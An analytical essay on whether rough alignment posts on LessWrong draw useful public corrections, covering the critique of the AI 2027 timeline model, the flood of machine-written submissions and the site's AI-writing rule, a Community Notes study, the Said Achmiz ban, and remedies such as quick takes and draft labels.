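One of its models forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the leading AI company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model extended a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. If the trend is exponential, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time. The team gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, on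 which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *T*, infinitely many doublings take *T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + …, or 10*T* in total. With a first doubling of six months, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in five years.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked this curve and much else. titotal is a computational physicist who worked on the critique in his spare time. He found the team open to criticism, and Lifland checked the article for errors before he posted it in June.

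He objected that the team had fixed the 10% figure without explaining it or allowing for uncertainty about it, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. He also tried absurd starting points. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025) that something was wrong, since nobody would give a superhuman coder a 5.8% chance of arriving in 2025 if current AI could only manage tasks of fifteen nanoseconds. The sum above helps explain this result. A far lower starting point adds many doublings, but on the superexponential curve they can never take more than 10*T* in total.

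The team's reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepted some of the criticisms but rejected most. Fixing a bug in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up AI research was enough to make the median forecast about nine months later. The team also addressed other problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, and made a few improvements of its own. Together, the changes moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

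The bug had also made the model fit past data badly. The superexponential version fitted much better after the fix, though the team admitted this was luck, since it hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

The two sides moved further apart on the superexponential curve. The team agreed that its original argument was underdeveloped, but on reflection decided it should have given the curve more than 45% weight. It reasoned that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, and that an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. Readers could confirm the coding error but had no comparable way to settle how progress would accelerate, so the revisions improved the calculation without showing that the new date was right.

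Polishing and private review had not caught the bug, so finished work can benefit from public criticism too. But titotal could find it only because the team had published runnable code. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader described experimenting with the code and setting the chance of superexponential growth to nearly zero because the curve looked suspicious, but that reader still missed many of the problems titotal found.

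Mowshowitz explained the critique with the same reasoning as Cunningham's law, without naming it. He wrote that the way to get such a thoughtful critique is to "post the wrong answer (at length) on the internet", then listen and improve the model. He was describing how the episode had worked, while the team said it published to show where its dates came from and to give other people something to build on or criticize.

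### How these cases became known

Mowshowitz also noted why titotal responded to AI 2027. Titotal had at first been happy to ignore it and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed his mind because it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. Most rough posts never get that much attention.

All three cases had unusual advantages. LessWrong's founder wrote *AGI Ruin*, the ELK contest offered thousands of dollars for a good idea, and AI 2027 had a huge audience. They are well known because people responded to them, so they can show how criticism works but not how often rough posts receive it. They leave out rough posts that drew no reply and those whose authors accepted a bad correction. Unknown authors probably wrote a disproportionate share of these missing posts, since they have the most trouble getting replies.

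If only one rough post in fifty led to a useful correction, and people remembered only those posts, every example they could name would be a success. A fair test would be to take all the rough alignment posts from one month, including those with no comments, and count how many of their authors changed something important because of a reply.

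## Noise, reputation and the forums' remedies

Counting every rough post from one month would now be harder, because most newcomers' submissions to LessWrong look machine-written. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) ran samples of the site's posts through Pangram, an AI-text detector that the moderators rely on. It flagged 74% of submissions by new users and 6% of posts by established users in 2026, up from 16% and 3% in 2024.

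Each percentage comes from only 80 posts, so the 74% could be off by about ten points either way. The rise among established users amounts to about three posts and may be due to chance, but the jump among newcomers is much too big to be explained that way.

Ruby, who helps run LessWrong, tested the detector on 1,226 passages from before 2020, picking ones that seemed likely to fool it. It flagged none of them, so its false-alarm rate on similar text is probably below 0.25%. The test is weaker evidence about people writing today, because some of them may have picked up habits from reading chatbot prose.

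### Cheap drafts and scarce readers

In July 2025 a LessWrong moderator estimated in a quick take, a short informal post, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an emergent mind they had found while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table soon lowered that figure to about eight a day for the previous month, not counting comments, compared with less than one a day in the past. On a typical morning the moderators had about 30 new users to process, including some left over from days when they had put the job off, and they guessed that they rejected more than three-quarters for AI writing.

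Chatbots may have been sending these people to LessWrong. One user spent twenty minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and every answer included the site.

By about March 2026 the moderators were getting fewer of these posts and more reports of machine learning experiments run with a chatbot's help. The reports looked plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. Their authors often wrote that they weren't experts but had made a good-faith effort to check the work. An honest author of a rough post might write the same thing. The moderators disagreed about a couple of these submissions.

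Machine-written drafts make Cunningham's law less reliable because they take almost no effort to produce, while the number of expert readers stays the same. Suppose an expert has time to read ten strangers' drafts a week. If ten people post sincere drafts, the expert can read them all. If thirty machine-written drafts arrive as well and the expert can't tell which are which, each sincere draft has only a one in four chance of being read.

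Moderators prevent some of this by filtering, but they too have little time. One moderator estimated that skimming and rejecting about a dozen obviously machine-written posts takes 5 to 15 minutes a day, or roughly a minute each. In a review that short, a moderator could easily reject a newcomer who has a good idea but a confusing first paragraph.

Moderators need to judge whether a poster will learn from the replies, as well as how good the post is. LessWrong has tolerated weak posts by beginners partly because beginners do learn this way. One commenter pointed out that machine-written posts may soon be as good as a student's, or better, without anybody learning from the feedback. A reader who spends half an hour correcting a student may help produce a better researcher, but that time is wasted if the poster just pastes the objection into a chatbot and posts its answer.

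### The rule on AI-written posts

LessWrong's first rule on AI writing, the March 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, let established users write with AI if they vouched for everything in the result. They were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. First-time writers could not use any AI text.

The moderators replaced most of this in early 2026 with the rule in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put AI output in a block labelled with the model's name or in its own collapsible section. AI output includes AI text that a person edited and human text that an AI substantially edited, but not human text that an AI only lightly edited. Authors may use AI to find facts, arguments and examples if they write these up in their own words. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its detector, including posts by established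 users, whom it had previously treated more leniently. Labelling doesn't help newcomers much, since a first post made up mostly of AI blocks is unlikely to be accepted.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks. But an AI may have written a confident claim that the author isn't confident about at all. This is especially bad for a rough post, which is meant to expose the author's thinking to correction. An expert who corrects the AI's sentence is correcting a view that nobody holds, as with a deliberate falsehood.

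Neel Nanda, an AI interpretability researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He often dictates a draft, has an AI tidy it in his style, and then edits the result. The moderators replied that dictation with light editing was fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of the posts he listed. So the rule is looser in practice than a newcomer would gather from its wording.

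Another user wanted the moderators to judge posts by their content and ignore how people had produced them. That would treat good ideas in machine-written prose more fairly, but somebody would have to read every submission closely enough to find them. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the writer Gwern proposed that authors do that work instead, by improving AI text until it was worth reading. A detector can't check whether an author has done so, and the current rule is partly a substitute for that check.

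### How finished a post should be

People disagreed about standards on the forums well before chatbots made the problem worse. In 2023 one alignment writer asked colleagues to be much clearer, even to the point of self-parody. The writer wanted them to write down the steps they skip in their heads, link to their assumptions and explain each idea in several ways. The writer argued that confused newcomers need this because a pre-paradigmatic field has no textbook to fill in the gaps.

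Later that year the same writer added a correction, which ended with "Oops", because the advice had ignored how to post ideas that were "half-baked" or hard to describe.

Posting early conflicts with writing clearly. An author who can define every term and write out every step has usually finished most of the thinking, so a strict demand for clarity rules out the posts that need help most. But readers who can't tell what a draft means will correct things its author never meant. Authors can partly avoid this problem by saying clearly what they are confused about. For example, "I don't know what I mean by 'goal' here, and the argument may depend on it" gives readers something to work on.

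The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, has held Draft Amnesty events that invite people to post unfinished work. Some users feared that these events would lower the site's standards. Posting the drafts together limits that risk because readers know what to expect, but it also makes the drafts compete for attention.

Researchers also disagree about whether alignment work should be written for the forums at all. David Krueger, an AI researcher, has argued for academic papers, while Steven Byrnes, who publishes much of his alignment research as blog posts, has defended posts. A journal or conference assigns reviewers who have agreed to read the paper, so it doesn't have to compete for its first few readers. If three reviewers each have a 40% chance of catching an error, at least one of them will catch it 78% of the time. A forum post would need about 150 independent readers to match that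 if each had a 1% chance of catching the error and saying so. But reviews take months and arrive after the author has finished, which is too late for somebody deciding whether an idea is worth developing. Byrnes therefore has the better case for half-formed ideas, and Krueger has the better case for results that other people will build on.

### What a public correction costs

Authors may also hold back because they expect people to remember a public mistake. The largest relevant study concerns Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note once contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction.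 For comparison, they used similar posts with proposed notes that X hadn't displayed.

On average, a first correction didn't detectably change how many original posts people wrote (−0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to +2.6%) or reduce the number of misleading posts. But the quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand went on to post about 10% more than they otherwise would have.

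Other people did seem to reply less after a correction. In the first week, the average number of replies to each new post was about 45% lower than expected from the comparison. Averaged over four weeks, the drop was about 19%, but the confidence interval runs from 1% to 34%, and no single week after the first showed a clear effect. Chuai and colleagues treated this as exploratory, and they tested enough outcomes that some would look significant by chance. If the effect is real, a correction reduces the replies that an author following Cunningham's law depends on.

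An honest draft should do less harm to its author's reputation. The people in this study had presented something as true, and it was then publicly labelled misleading. The author of a rough post has already admitted that it may be wrong, so a reader who finds a mistake has less reason to feel deceived. According to LessWrong's guide, people who admit error there can also expect applause, which X doesn't promise.

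That promise may be worth less to strangers. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, a newcomer described posting on LessWrong for feedback and having the post rejected. The newcomer didn't mind harsh judgement ("you are doing me a favour telling me that I'm nut job") but wanted an explanation they could understand, and wondered how many others had the same experience. This one account can't establish that the rejection was wrong, but it shows how early the process can fail, since a post that never goes live gets no corrections from readers.

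The public page of rejected posts, announced in *[New] Rejected Content Section*, exists partly so that users can find good posts rejected by mistake. Few people are likely to look for them because so many of the posts there are machine-written.

Some readers also dismiss posts with unwelcome conclusions without checking the argument. One moderator has described LessWrong's debates about AI as tribal on several sides, and a commenter explained that people are tired of hearing each other's positions and dismiss a new post as one more claim from the other camp. Christiano's mostly unargued reply to Yudkowsky did well partly because people already trusted his judgement. An unknown author would probably have to argue every point, and might still not get a reply.

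### The critic LessWrong banned

In August 2025 LessWrong banned Said Achmiz, one of its most prolific critics, for three years. Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for about seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. In an earlier dispute, described in *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* (2023), the moderators said Achmiz was among the users who had drawn the most complaints since the site's relaunch.

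Habryka's case is that Achmiz's comments made much more work for authors than for Achmiz. Achmiz would ask an author for a definition or an example, often in a way that implied negligence. The author would write a long answer, Achmiz would dismiss it as inadequate, and this would go on until the author gave up. Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing it. If so, an author would need more than eight hours to answer ten comments that took ten minutes each to write.

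The critic can also stop replying at any point, while an author who does so seems to have no answer. Achmiz defended that inference, writing that if an author doesn't answer a simple request for clarification, "the author should be interpreted as ignorant". Other users and the moderators rejected this as a rule, but a new author wouldn't know that. The rule would be especially hard on rough posts, which are rough largely because they leave terms undefined and lack examples.

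Authors with enough karma could already ban Achmiz from their own posts. When one did so in July 2025, Achmiz and others called that author a coward, so using the tool could hurt an author's reputation too.

Habryka also conceded a lot to the other side. Many users had told him that LessWrong was valuable because it forced people to get their arguments together, and he thought Achmiz had helped keep it from becoming a place where people only praise each other.

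A friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 LessWrong posts replied in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). The friend had once emailed Achmiz about a passage that commenters had misunderstood. Achmiz criticized the explanation, then the rewrite, and then an analogy that the friend was fond of. The friend eventually cut the analogy, which a more tactful reader would have let stay, and thought the new version was less engaging but clear.

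The friend argued that the forum can't have the benefit without the unpleasantness, because it can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters point out errors, including minor ones. The friend also noticed that in the typical complaint Habryka described, authors called the criticism unrewarding or irrelevant but didn't say it was mistaken. One of the disputed threads supports this. An author had claimed that his explanation of yeast would let a reader make hard cider from apples, and Achmiz pointed to instructions according to which simple methods give poor results. That correction is useful, and readers can check it by making cider themselves.

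Both accounts are probably right about different people. The friend kept posting through years of harsh criticism, so that experience is weak evidence about authors who stopped. Habryka had talked to people who found posting unrewarding, but he didn't count how many left or compare them with similar authors whom Achmiz had never criticized. Researchers might be able to make that comparison with LessWrong's records, using a design much like the one Chuai and colleagues used on X.

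In the best example of harsh criticism working, the author had asked a trusted critic for it in private. Few people have that relationship with a stranger who comments on their first post. Habryka's worry seems stronger for newcomers, because if one leaves, the forum loses all their later drafts, while a gentler comment could have made the same correction.

### Labels, quick takes and private feedback

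The forums and their users have come up with several ways to make rough posts cheaper for everyone. Each involves a trade:

| Remedy | Cost it should reduce | What it may cost instead |
|---|---|---|
| Quick take | Time spent polishing and reading | Without a title, it is harder to find later |
| Epistemic status note | Readers' overconfidence and the author's embarrassment | Nothing much, but anyone can copy the wording |
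| "Half-baked" in the title | Time of readers who want finished work | The busiest experts may skip the post |
| Private feedback before posting | Public noise and public embarrassment | Far fewer people check the draft |
| Separate norms or a separate section for drafts | Pressure on authors and on the site's standards | Experts may not visit |

No one seems to have run a controlled test of these remedies on either forum. The moderator's estimate of 10 to 20 chatbot discoveries a day is a small example of a quick take working well. The moderator offered a guess without first preparing a report, and a colleague improved it with a table.

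Wikipedia offers some indirect support for epistemic status notes, because editors there were quicker to fix citations that already carried a sign of dispute. But each of those warnings concerned one paper, while a note like Gao's joke about deranged statements covers a whole post and mainly protects the author's reputation. It is unknown whether either kind of note reduces anchoring on LessWrong.

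A "half-baked" label in the title, rather than in a note inside the post, lets readers who want to avoid drafts skip the post without opening it. But the author may also lose the readers most able to help, unless the title names a problem they care about.

Private feedback is the best protection against embarrassment, but the people who need it most have the hardest time getting it. As of 2023, LessWrong's editor had a button for sending a draft to a team member, who usually responded within a day or two. Only users with at least 100 karma could use it, and an author with no karma probably doesn't have many well-informed friends on the site either. Private readers also miss things, as the reviewers of AI 2027 did. They are most useful for catching obvious problems, so public readers can spend their time on the rest.

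A separate section might help newcomers more. One user suggested that LessWrong raise its bar for ordinary posts and open a channel with lower standards for students' work. Beginners' drafts would then not compete with finished research, and experts could choose when to teach. The channel would only work if some experts did teach there, and moderators would still have to keep out machine-written posts.

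Anyone can now get some private feedback from an AI model. In the comments on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one user described asking a model how a particular kind of alignment researcher might respond to a draft. The user reported that the post was now much better and still unpublished. The user got corrections without taking up an expert's time, but nobody else could read the idea or point out what the model had missed.
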